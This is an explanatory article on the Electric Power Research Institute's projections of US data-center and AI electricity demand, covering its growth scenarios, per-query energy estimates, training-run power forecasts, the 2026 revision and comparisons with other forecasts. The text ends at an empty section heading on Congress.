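# The Electric Power Research Institute and its forecasts of AI data-center electricity demand

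## The institute and its 2024 projection of data-center electricity use

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is a US nonprofit that researches the generation, delivery and use of electricity. Most of its members are electric utilities. In May 2024, EPRI published a projection that data centers could use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030, compared with about 4% in 2023. The range became a common reference in the debate over AI's demand for power, and EPRI revised it in 2026.

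### Who founded EPRI, who pays for it and who governs it

Utilities founded EPRI in 1972 under pressure. Until then they had left research mostly to their equipment manufacturers. In November 1965 a cascading blackout cut off 30 million people in eight northeastern states and two Canadian provinces, according to EPRI Journal's *An Enduring Mission* (2022). Criticism of the industry followed, and in the early 1970s Senators Magnuson and Hollings proposed a federal agency that would do the utilities' research and tax them to pay for it. EPRI Journal's *Perceptions of EPRI* (1978) describes the industry's response. In 1971 its leaders won the backing of the state utility regulators' association, which opened the way for utilities to recover research costs through customers' rates. In March 1972 two executives, Shearon Harris and Charles Luce, persuaded the Senate committee to give the industry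 a year to set up its own institute. Harris promised to support the senators' bill if the industry failed.

EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* reports revenue of $509.6 million for 2025. Membership fees made up $244.4 million of this. Another $261.8 million was "supplemental" funding, which mostly pays for particular projects and included $67.3 million from federal and state contracts and grants. EPRI's members account for about 90% of US electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*. EPRI's 2025 terms for one member, East Kentucky Power Cooperative, set a minimum payment of $250,000 for research outside nuclear power. ProPublica's *Electric Power Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of tax filings, lists zero contributions for 2024.

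Utilities also fill most of the board. Under EPRI's *Board of Directors Committee Charters* (2024), sixteen directors come from members of the Edison Electric Institute (the trade association of investor-owned utilities), four from public power companies and three from rural cooperatives. An advisory council proposes candidates for the external seats. The 38 people listed in EPRI's *Board of Directors Roster* (2025) included an executive of the chip maker Nvidia, a J.P. Morgan banker and a Georgia Tech academic. The American Public Power Association reported that Michael Innocenzo of the utility Exelon became chair in May 2026.

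EPRI nevertheless calls itself independent. Chauncey Starr, its first president, took the job on condition that the research would be independent and serve society at large. In a self-description printed in T&D World's *Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI)*, the institute says it does not "advocate for any specific company, sector, or technology". This claim of independence is about how EPRI conducts and reports research, and cannot extend to its funding or board seats. Whether the utilities' interest in rising demand biases the forecasts is a separate question.

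### Power, energy and the starting load

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of one billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity used over time. Load is the industry's word for the electricity that a customer or group of customers draws from the grid. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year. Developers usually describe a data center in gigawatts or megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), while EPRI's projection is in terawatt-hours, and people who quote the two together often confuse them.

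EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a white paper by Wilson, Patel and Aljbour, starts from an estimate that US data centers used 152.1 TWh in 2023, an average load of 17.4 GW.

Every later figure in the projection is a multiple of this number, so its origin matters. An appendix to the white paper gives estimates for 44 states, which add up to the national figure. EPRI cites market surveys by two property firms, CBRE and Cushman & Wakefield, and federal electricity statistics as its sources for them. Many of the state figures are exact multiples of 8,760 megawatt-hours, which is what one megawatt uses if it runs all year. Hawaii and Kansas each have exactly one megawatt's worth, and North Dakota has exactly 447. Someone probably multiplied a number of megawatts for each of these states by the hours in a year. The published tables don't show whether those megawatts were average loads, which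 would make the calculation sound, or the rated capacity of the buildings. If they were rated capacity, the results are too high, since data centers seldom draw all the power their equipment could take.

EPRI had two datasets that disagreed about recent consumption, so it presented each projection to 2030 as a range whose width reflects that disagreement. The figures people quote are the midpoints of these ranges. The International Energy Agency's estimate of US data-center consumption was much higher, at 200 TWh in 2022 (S&P Global, 2024). That is almost a third more than EPRI's 152 TWh, a difference equal to nearly three years of growth at 10% a year, though the two organizations may not have counted the same facilities.

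### Four growth rates and where they came from

Anyone forecasting data-center electricity use from 2023 had reason to give a wide range, because it was unclear whether better chips and software would absorb the new demand from AI, as they had absorbed growth after 2010. Data-center load grew from 2000 to 2010 as the internet spread, then stayed flat until about 2017 even though the amount of computing kept rising. Servers had become more efficient, and companies had closed small computer rooms and moved the work to large cloud facilities. Buildings also improved, as shown by the usual measure, power usage effectiveness, which is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. In EPRI's figures, the US average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, but only to 1.55 by 2023, so the easy savings in cooling and other overheads were mostly gone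 by the time AI arrived.

EPRI projected data-center electricity use from growth rates it had collected from others, rather than building its own model. It made each rate a scenario, a projection that follows from a stated assumption.

The lowest rate, 3.7% a year, comes from the market-data company Statista. It is a projection of the industry's financial growth, made before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Using it for electricity assumes that load grows at the same rate as revenue. There is no particular reason to expect this, since prices and the electricity used per dollar of sales both change. In the press release for the white paper, EPRI (2024) described the low scenario as one of limited public uptake of AI tools and high gains in efficiency. Those conditions could plausibly keep growth as low as 3.7%, but the rate was not derived from them.

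The 5% rate comes from an expert assessment commissioned by EPRI. The 10% rate comes from both an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey and a second expert assessment, which EPRI commissioned in the summer of 2023. EPRI's reference list dates the McKinsey article to 2022, too early to reflect much of the boom in generative AI. The 15% rate also comes from an expert assessment, and assumes rapid expansion of AI applications and limited efficiency gains. EPRI does not name these experts. Its reference list has a single entry for them, a set of interviews with data-center specialists that the research firm PreScouter conducted for EPRI in 2023.

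From there the calculation is compound growth over seven years. In the 10% case:

152.1 TWh × 1.10⁷ = 152.1 × 1.949 ≈ 296 TWh

To turn this into a share of national consumption, EPRI assumed that all other load would grow by 1% a year. Its published percentages are consistent with roughly 3,780 TWh of other load in 2023, which would grow to about 4,050 TWh in 2030. Data centers would then account for 296 of about 4,350 TWh, or 6.8%. The share would be 7.3% if other load did not grow and 6.4% if it grew by 2% a year. The choice among the four data-center growth rates changes the share much more.

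| Scenario | Annual growth | Source of the rate | Use in 2030 | As a steady load | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7% | Statista, industry revenue | 196 TWh | 22 GW | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 5% | Commissioned expert | 214 TWh | 24 GW | 5.0% |
| High | 10% | McKinsey and a commissioned expert | 296 TWh | 34 GW | 6.8% |
| Higher | 15% | Commissioned expert | 404 TWh | 46 GW | 9.1% |

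The highest and lowest results differ by 208 TWh a year, about the output of 24 large reactors running full-time. That range is too wide to be much help to a utility planner deciding how much to build. The highest figure, the 9.1% that most people remember, rests on the judgment of one unnamed expert.

### The state figures

EPRI then applied the same four national growth rates to data centers in each state, again assuming 1% annual growth in all other load. The best-known result is Virginia's. Data centers there used 33.9 TWh in 2023, or 25.6% of the state's electricity. At 15% annual growth, they would use 89.9 TWh in 2030. The rest of the state's load would grow from about 98 TWh to about 106 TWh, so the data-center share would be 46.0%. The share would be 29.3% at the lowest growth rate, and the average across the four scenarios is 36%. North Dakota has the second-highest share, with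 15.4% in 2023 and 31.1% in the highest case, and Nebraska, Iowa, Oregon and Wyoming all end up near 24%.

EPRI's method keeps each state's share of the national data-center load at its 2023 level. Virginia had 22% in 2023, so it has 22% in 2030, whatever happens to land prices, power supply or local opinion. The weakness of this method is easiest to see in a state that began with very little load. EPRI estimates that data centers in Indiana used 0.19 TWh in 2023, equivalent to a constant load of 22 MW. In the highest scenario, with 15% annual growth, they use 0.51 TWh in 2030. Yet EPRI describes a typical new data center as a load of 100 to 1,000 MW, and a single 100 MW center running steadily would use 0.88 TWh a year, more than that scenario projects for the whole state. That same spring, the chief executive of the utility company NiSource told investors that northern Indiana was "ripe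 for datacenter development", a remark that S&P Global quoted next to EPRI's figures.

EPRI recognized this. "In reality, load growth is unlikely to be spread evenly," Wilson and colleagues wrote, and they listed what draws developers to a site: strong internet connections, cheap power and land, few natural disasters, skilled labor, nearby users, and room for backup generators. They also noted that utilities' own long-term plans had begun to imply different growth rates in different regions, which the state projections ignore. The 46% is therefore an estimate of how large the data-center share would become if Virginia kept its present portion of a national boom, not a forecast for the state.

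The 2023 columns are more useful than the 2030 ones because they show that the load was already concentrated, with about 80% of it in fifteen states. Within those states, data centers cluster in a few counties, so a state's share can understate the strain on the local grid. Dominion Energy, which serves the Virginia cluster, told investors in early 2024 that a single data center had historically needed 30 MW or more, but that it now regularly received requests for 300 MW to several gigawatts from campuses with several buildings. A constant load of one gigawatt would add 8.76 TWh a year, about a quarter of what all the data centers in Virginia used in 2023.

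### What the range can and cannot show

EPRI called the exercise a "bounding analysis" of sources it had surveyed as of November 2023. The analysis bounds the range of opinion, and its results are modest but useful. It shows that informed people, asked at about the same time or a little earlier, gave growth rates that differed by a factor of four, and that the load rises even at the lowest rate. It also converts each rate into terawatt-hours so that others can see what is at stake.

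EPRI assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. The white paper gives no reason to think 10% growth more likely than 5%, or the middle of the range more likely than its ends, and it does not rule out growth above 15%. Readers tend to assume probabilities of their own, and EPRI encouraged this by opening its press release with the statement that data centers could consume "up to 9%" of US electricity. *Data centers may use 9 percent of US electricity by 2030* (Quinn, 2024) reported only the two upper scenarios, in which data centers use 6.8% and 9.1% of US electricity, and associated them with "steady rates of AI adoption". Anyone who relied on that article would have thought that 6.8% was EPRI's lowest projection and that EPRI had never considered 5% growth.

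AI is nearly absent from the white paper's calculation, despite the subtitle *Analyzing Artificial Intelligence and Data Center Energy Consumption*. Several pages discuss AI and include an estimate that a ChatGPT request takes ten times the electricity of a Google search. But the calculation doesn't include the number of requests, the number of chips or the energy each one needs. AI affects the result only through the experts' assumptions when they chose growth rates. EPRI put AI's share of data-center electricity at 10% to 20%, or about 15 to 30 TWh in 2023. The highest scenario adds 252 TWh by 2030, but EPRI did not estimate how much of the increase would come from AI and how much from ordinary cloud computing, video and storage. Readers therefore couldn't use the white paper to recalculate the total if AI use were half of what the expert who chose the 15% rate expected.

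EPRI also excluded cryptocurrency mining to keep the focus on ordinary data centers and AI, and suggested studying it separately. According to figures EPRI cites, mining used around 110 TWh worldwide in 2022, about a third as much as conventional data centers. A forecast that includes mining will therefore be higher than EPRI's for reasons unrelated to AI.

EPRI also did not count the projects that developers were planning, and in 2024 such a count would have been hard to trust. Utilities often received several requests for one project, from its owner and from developers who hoped to work for the owner, and a single project might involve inquiries about connections in several places at once. The requests still mattered because of timing. EPRI estimated that a developer could build and connect a data center in one to three years, while a new transmission line takes four or more. A utility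 that waits for certainty will therefore be late, but building for every request may leave its other customers to pay for lines that nobody needs. EPRI's three recommendations all address this problem: making data centers more efficient and more flexible about when and where they draw power (an idea EPRI later tested under the name DCFlex), having developers and utilities coordinate much earlier, and building better tools for forecasting large single loads.

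## Estimates of the power AI itself uses: one ChatGPT query and one training run

In its 2024 white paper, EPRI gave figures of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request and about 0.3 watt-hours for a Google search, a roughly tenfold difference. EPRI did not use this ratio to calculate its growth scenarios, so an error in it would not affect them. In 2025 EPRI published a forecast of the power needed to train the largest AI models. Training is the computation that produces a model, whereas the ChatGPT figure covers inference, the computation a finished model does to answer a request.

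### Where the 2.9 watt-hours came from

EPRI took both numbers from de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, a short commentary in the journal *Joule*. De Vries had built the ChatGPT figure on a cost model that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In that model, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, were trying to work out what ChatGPT cost in dollars and what a similar service would do to Google's profits. They assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 responses, or 195 million responses a day, and calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. The electricity figure follows if each server draws 6.5 kilowatts, its full capacity, all day:

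3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564,000 kWh a day

564,000 kWh ÷ 195 million requests ≈ 0.0029 kWh, or 2.9 Wh

The guess about traffic hardly changes the result per request, because Patel and Ahmad built their model up from the cost of a single response, and twice as many users would need about twice as many servers. The length of the response has a large effect. They assumed 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), which is about 1,500 words and far more than most people get back from a chatbot. The power assumption is also high, because Patel and Ahmad expected the hardware to sit idle half the time. However, the 6.5 kW covers only the server, not the building's cooling. De Vries described the result as "at most" 2.9 Wh per request, but EPRI omitted that qualifier.

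De Vries also reached about 3 Wh by multiplying 0.3 Wh by ten. The ratio came from the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, who had told Reuters that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The chairman was talking about cost, not electricity, and because the calculation assumes a ratio of ten, it can't be evidence for that ratio.

The 0.3 Wh search figure is much older. Google (2009) published it in a blog post rebutting the claim that a search uses half the energy of boiling a kettle. It covers answering an average query plus a share of earlier work such as building the search index. EPRI therefore compared an outsider's estimate from 2023 with a figure Google had published fifteen years before EPRI's white paper. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka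 and colleagues (2025) think the figure is probably too high for a present-day search, but they know of no newer one.

EPRI also repeated an apparent mistake by de Vries, who estimated that adding a ChatGPT-like model to every Google search would use 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per search. The upper figure comes from Patel and Ahmad's estimate that Google would need 512,821 servers, using 80 gigawatt-hours a day. They had sized that fleet for 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day, but de Vries divided its electricity use by 9 billion. Dividing by 27.6 billion gives 2.9 Wh again, as expected for the same chatbot.

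### What later estimates count

Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, published early in 2025 by a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, redid the calculation for OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, at two arithmetic operations per parameter:

2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations

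An Nvidia H100 chip can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed that it achieves a tenth of this when serving users. At that rate, the answer takes about one second of one chip's time. Including its share of the power used by the server and the building, a chip can draw 1,500 watts, and Epoch AI assumed that it draws 70% of this in practice. One second at 1,050 watts uses 0.29 Wh. Most of the difference from 2.9 Wh comes from the shorter answer, and the rest from a newer chip and a somewhat smaller model. The estimate is still uncertain, since OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o and other defensible assumptions gave Epoch AI results from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

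Two companies with access to real data then published figures close to Epoch AI's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed the number but criticized the lack of detail. Altman did not say which models or query lengths it covered, or whether it included cooling and idle machines. Google gave far more detail in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). The median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh in May 2025: 0.14 Wh for the active AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory around them, 0.02 Wh for machines kept idle in reserve, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and other overheads. An older, narrower method of counting gave 0.10 Wh for the same prompt, so estimates can differ by more than a factor of two depending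 on the method.

Google reports a median, which describes a typical prompt, but total electricity use depends on the average, which a small number of very long requests can pull up. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, large models on H100 chips use a median of 0.31 Wh per query, but serving a billion queries takes 0.7 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each. Part of the difference is an allowance for spare machines, networking and uneven demand, and the rest comes from the long queries. If a tenth of the billion queries went to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

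In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave Epoch AI's newer figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model, which Epoch AI had left out of its earlier figure of 0.3 Wh, so the increase does not show that chatbots have become less efficient.

The widest comparison is *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates. Bahi adjusted the estimates so that they all include the AI chips, the rest of the server, and the facility's overhead, but exclude idle machines and the manufacture of the hardware. The last column of the table divides Bahi's reference values by Google's 0.3 Wh.

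| Use | Energy | Multiple of the 2009 search figure |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | about 1 |
| One generated image | 1.2 Wh | 4 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 10 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 16 |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | about 400 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 500 |

The ten-to-one ratio is therefore far too high for an ordinary chat answer, about right by coincidence for a question about a long document, and far too low for video or agents. If a search now uses less than 0.3 Wh, every multiple in the table should be higher.

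The evidence gets weaker toward the bottom of the table. For ordinary chat, Bahi found five independent estimates within a factor of 1.8 of one another. For reasoning models, the estimates range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of the ten used for the reference value come from a single modeling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), a paper on running agents when the grid is cleaner, relies on a published estimate of 33.8 Wh for one long prompt to GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting. The agent figures come from analysts who multiplied the tokens in their own usage logs by an assumed energy per token. Still, agents almost certainly use much more energy than chat, because they call a model repeatedly to finish one task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents consume orders of magnitude more tokens than chat does.

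The mix of AI uses matters much more to the grid than the disputed energy use of a chat query. ChatGPT users sent about a billion messages a day in early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Even at 2.9 Wh each, that would be a steady load of 0.12 GW, less than 1% of what US data centers drew in 2023. Bahi calculates that a billion people each using 24 Wh a day would create an average load of 1 GW. On that basis, ten short chat answers per person per day would require 0.14 GW, while one delegated coding task per person per day would require more than 6 GW, though no one yet knows how many people will delegate tasks every day.

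### How the 2025 forecast turns computation into power

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts the power that the largest single training run will need, including cooling and other equipment in the building. Epoch AI prepared the report under contract, and one of its two principal investigators, Joshua You, had also made the 0.3 Wh estimate.

Training runs had already grown quickly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis, at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. Developers scale up because models have so far improved predictably with more computation.

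The total computation in a run equals the power of the cluster, times the computation it gets from each unit of energy, times the length of the run. Power therefore grows at the rate of computation, divided by the growth in efficiency and the growth in duration. In EPRI's worked example, computation grows fourfold each year, chips become 40% more efficient and runs become 26% longer:

4 ÷ (1.40 × 1.26) ≈ 2.27

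Power then more than doubles each year, which is close to what Epoch AI had observed. For the years to 2030, EPRI changed some of the rates:

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Efficiency of hardware | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% |
| Length of a run | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% |
| Resulting power | 2.2 times | 2.2 to 2.9 times |

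The higher efficiency rate assumes that developers switch to less precise numbers in their calculations, which could double the work a chip does per watt. Duration grows more slowly because runs already last around 100 days, and chips and methods improve so fast that anyone who trains for more than about 15 months will lose to a rival who starts later with better equipment. EPRI drew random values from these ranges many times and got a median growth rate of 2.6 times a year. The middle of each range gives the same result: 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6.

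Over five years, growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year multiplies power by 52 to 205. EPRI reports a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030. Its main text gives a starting point of around 100 MW, which would produce a range of 5 to 20 GW, but an appendix puts the trend line at about 80 MW in early 2025, which fits the published range. The difference between the two starting points is small compared with the spread between the growth rates.

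The assumption about duration deserves more suspicion because it is the main reason the forecast rises faster than the past trend. If runs kept lengthening by 26% a year instead of slowing to 15%, the middle estimate for 2030 would fall from about 9 GW to under 6 GW. EPRI acknowledges that the factors may not be independent. A developer who can't train for longer could build a bigger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or settle for less computation. The power capacity of the leading AI supercomputers, measured directly, has grown by a factor of only 1.95 a year. At that rate, 80 MW would grow to 2.3 GW in 2030, well below the bottom of EPRI's range.

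### From 5 GW to over 50 GW

EPRI also estimated the total capacity of AI data centers in the United States at about 5 GW in 2025 and more than 50 GW by 2030. The 2025 figure assumes that the United States has half of a worldwide total of 10 GW, which is based on chip sales and estimates by the research organization RAND. In one dataset of large AI clusters, the United States had 75% of the computing performance, while the International Energy Agency put the country's share of all data-center electricity use at 45%.

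EPRI compared four ways of projecting growth. Extending the recent trend in installed Nvidia chips gives 60 GW in 2030, and assuming an aggressive expansion of chip production gives 70 GW. If the hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centers) keep raising their investment by 40% a year, the result is 50 GW. If investment grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence has forecast, the result is 30 GW. The headline figure of "more than 50 GW" therefore depends on spending growing at roughly the 2025 rate for several more years.

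If AI data centers drew 70% of their capacity on average, as EPRI assumed elsewhere in the white paper, 50 GW of capacity would use about 307 TWh a year. That is slightly more than the 296 TWh EPRI had projected fifteen months earlier, in its 10% scenario, for all US data centers in 2030, including those not used for AI.

### The forecast against events since 2025

Developers seldom publish how much power a training run uses, so the best available check on the forecast is the sites they are building. The forecast implies that the largest run would need roughly 0.4 to 0.7 GW at the start of 2027 and 1 to 2 GW by 2028. The plans EPRI listed in August 2025 would more than meet that need. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, and Meta's in Louisiana 1.5 GW by the end of 2027. An Amazon campus in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic was to open with 450 MW and eventually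 reach 2.2 GW. Other plans already looked doubtful. Microsoft had paused later phases of a 1.5 GW site in Wisconsin, and an early plan for a 5 GW OpenAI campus may have been dropped.

Ostrovsky reports that, as of July 2026, Meta expected to open the 1.7 GW first phase of a new data center by early 2028. A training run that used most of that power would fall within EPRI's range for 2028. Ostrovsky also reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, slightly slower than the lowest growth rate in EPRI's range. Doubling every year from Grok 3's 150 MW would give 4.8 GW in 2030. Ostrovsky nevertheless writes that training could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. Even starting from 150 MW, that would require power to grow about 2.3-fold a year. Growth so far suggests the lower part of the 4 to 16 GW range is more likely.

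Total capacity may be higher than EPRI forecast. Ostrovsky puts AI's worldwide power use at tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. EPRI's figure of 10 GW for 2025 would have grown to 17 to 22 GW by then at 40% to 70% a year, so Ostrovsky's estimate alone is too vague to show whether capacity is above the forecast. But Ostrovsky also finds that data centers' power requirements have been doubling each year, and says US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues, twice EPRI's headline figure.

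Rising costs could end either trend. The Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion, and the cost of training frontier models has grown by 2.4 times a year. Five more years at that rate would raise the cost of a single cluster to more than $500 billion, well above the $371 billion that Bloomberg expected hyperscalers to invest in all their AI data centers in 2025. EPRI says that growth this fast must slow eventually, almost certainly by the 2030s, but its range for 2030 assumes no slowdown in the growth of computation.

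The forecast also leaves out limits on power supply, and EPRI questions whether a 10 GW run will be feasible by 2030. The largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW. Ostrovsky is more optimistic about supply because electricity is cheap compared with chips and companies will pay to get it. Developers that can't get a grid connection quickly have installed their own gas turbines, and xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

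AI companies can also split a training run between sites. Google has trained Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites must constantly exchange updates to the model, which takes a lot of fiber-optic cable and gets less efficient with distance. But a 4 GW run could then appear to utilities as separate loads of a gigawatt or less, perhaps in different service areas. A large site may also never host a run of the size it was built for. Amazon may use its Indiana campus for smaller models or for inference if such large runs prove unnecessary. The local utility would still have to power the campus, because the chips cost too much to leave idle.

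## The 2026 projection, other forecasts and their use in public decisions

By early 2026, developers had announced so many campuses like Amazon's in Indiana that EPRI changed its method. Its May 2024 white paper had applied experts' growth rates to data centers' existing electricity use. The February 2026 revision, *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), counted projects instead.

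### From growth rates to a count of projects

EPRI divided the project pipeline into data centers under construction, in advanced planning and in early planning, then assumed how much of each group would be running by 2030. The assumptions appear in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026):

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Use in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
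|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 380 TWh | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | about 580 TWh | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 790 TWh | 17% |

The Medium figure in terawatt-hours is an estimate based on the 13% share. Data centers used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, so their consumption doubles in six years even in the Low case.

A count of projects shows where load is likely to appear, which the 2024 method could not do. EPRI's highest scenario in May 2024 projected less data-center load for all of Indiana than a single 100 MW data center would add. In the new Medium case, data centers use more than 20% of the electricity in Indiana, Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Virginia's share rises to 41–59% in the FAQs and 39–57% in EPRI's brief on the same study. The top of the 2024 range for Virginia was 46%.

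EPRI's projection stops at 2030 because its method can't forecast demand much further ahead than developers plan. EPRI expects projects that nobody has announced yet to determine growth after that.

### Which 2024 projection is 60% lower

EPRI says that the new range is about 60% higher than its 2024 projection, but both ends are nearly double those of its May 2024 range, 196 to 404 TWh. The 60% comparison is probably with a less well-known report published that October, *Powering Data Centers* (2024), which used growth rates of 6%, 12% and 18% a year and put data centers at 5% to 11% of US electricity in 2030.

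The arithmetic fits the October report. If the 2026 figures are 60% higher, the earlier ones were about 238 and 494 TWh. Working back seven years at 6% and 18% gives almost the same load for 2023:

238 TWh ÷ 1.06⁷ ≈ 158 TWh

494 TWh ÷ 1.18⁷ ≈ 155 TWh

Either figure is about 4% of US electricity in 2023, the share EPRI gave in October. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI* (Scott, 2026), an EPRI slide deck, also plots the new scenarios against Low, Medium and High lines labeled "EPRI (2024)". The October report had three scenarios with those names, while the May paper had four scenarios.

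EPRI has not made this easy to see, because its brief links to the May paper when it mentions the 2024 projection. News reports added to the confusion. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) describes EPRI as "more than doubling" its 2024 estimate, which slightly overstates the increase from the May range and greatly overstates the increase from October's.

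The two baselines also differ in whether they include cryptocurrency mining. EPRI left it out in May 2024 but included it in October and again in 2026, so only the 60% figure, not the near-doubling, compares estimates with the same coverage. Mining makes a large difference in some places. According to an EPRI post on the 2026 study, Texas matches Virginia in total data-center demand only when mining is included.

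### Why announced capacity overstates demand

Spread evenly over a year, the High case is an average load of about 90 GW:

790 TWh ÷ 8.76 ≈ 90 GW

For the same scenario, EPRI also gives a nominal IT capacity of 132 GW, which is the power the computing equipment is rated to draw. Treating this figure as the load on the grid would overstate that load by almost half. Nominal capacity excludes cooling, so the buildings could in principle draw more than 132 GW.

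Data centers draw less than their nominal capacity because operators take years to fill a new one with equipment and seldom run all of it at full power. In Dominion Energy's part of Virginia, data centers had about 5 GW of nominal capacity in 2023, but their metered demand peaked at 3.1 GW. EPRI checked the meter reading against the load on the whole grid, where both the peak and the minimum had risen by roughly 3 GW.

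EPRI's own conversion from capacity to electricity use still looks high. In 2024, each gigawatt of nominal capacity in the United States carried an average load of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 GW. The projections for 2030 imply 0.68 GW in the High case and 0.77 GW in the Low case. At the 2024 ratios, the High case's 132 GW of capacity would use about 580 to 690 TWh a year, rather than the projected 790. The ratio could rise, because AI centers may well run closer to capacity than older ones and slower construction would leave fewer buildings half-empty.

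### What other forecasters expect

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the US government funds, bases its forecast on equipment instead of buildings. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses past and forecast shipments of servers and AI chips, from the market-research firms IDC and Omdia, to estimate how many machines will be switched on each year, assuming that an AI server lasts five years. It multiplies that number by the average power each machine would draw, then adds storage, networking, cooling and other overheads. The reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh. If every uncertain assumption were wrong in the same direction, the result could be as low as 521 TWh or as high as 843 TWh.

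Of those assumptions, the ones about servers that answer users' requests affect the projection most. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 these servers run at 20% of their computing capability on average, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. Raising both numbers to 30% adds 133 TWh, and there is little measured data to determine which is right.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of installed capacity in 2030. Like EPRI's projection, this figure is based on a count of projects. BloombergNEF also ran a scenario based on expected sales of AI chips. It treats this scenario as an upper bound because the scenario ignores limits on energy supply. The chip scenario is 42 GW higher in 2030, according to Utility Dive (2026).

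| Forecast | Date | Method | Coverage | Result for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | February 2026 | Projects, discounted by stage | Data centers and cryptocurrency mining | 380 to 790 TWh; 9% to 17% of US electricity |
| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Equipment shipments | Data centers without mining | 649 TWh (521 to 843); 11.8% |
| International Energy Agency | Early 2025 | Similar to Smith and colleagues | Data centers | about 430 TWh |
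| BloombergNEF, main forecast | July 2026 | Projects judged likely to open | Installed capacity, not energy | 118 GW; about 12% |
| BloombergNEF, chip scenario | July 2026 | Expected sales of AI chips | AI servers only | about 160 GW |

The overlap between the EPRI and Berkeley Lab forecasts is the best support for either, because an error in one's data need not affect the other's. A speculator can announce a campus without ordering any chips, and that announcement doesn't affect a forecast based on chip shipments. The two methods are not fully independent, since both assume that AI companies will keep spending. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and IDC extrapolates beyond that. Smith and colleagues also had to assume that every custom AI chip designed by an American company ends up in the United States, which probably makes their total too high.

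BloombergNEF's agreement with EPRI is weaker evidence because both count announced projects, and a campus that never opens could easily be on both lists. The International Energy Agency's method is close to Berkeley Lab's, but its result is a third lower. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments. The agency also made its projection more than a year earlier.

Percentages can also mislead. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is more than EPRI's Medium case but a smaller share of US electricity, 11.8% against 13%, because Smith and colleagues divide by a forecast in which all other load grows by 24% between 2024 and 2030. The same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total that EPRI's figures imply.

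Forecasters disagree even on how much electricity data centers use now. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts it at 366 TWh in 2025, while Berkeley Lab's figures imply about 234 TWh. S&P Global's forecast of 728 TWh in 2030 is therefore only about double its 2025 estimate, whereas Berkeley Lab's reference case nearly triples from its lower estimate.

### EPRI's numbers in Congress

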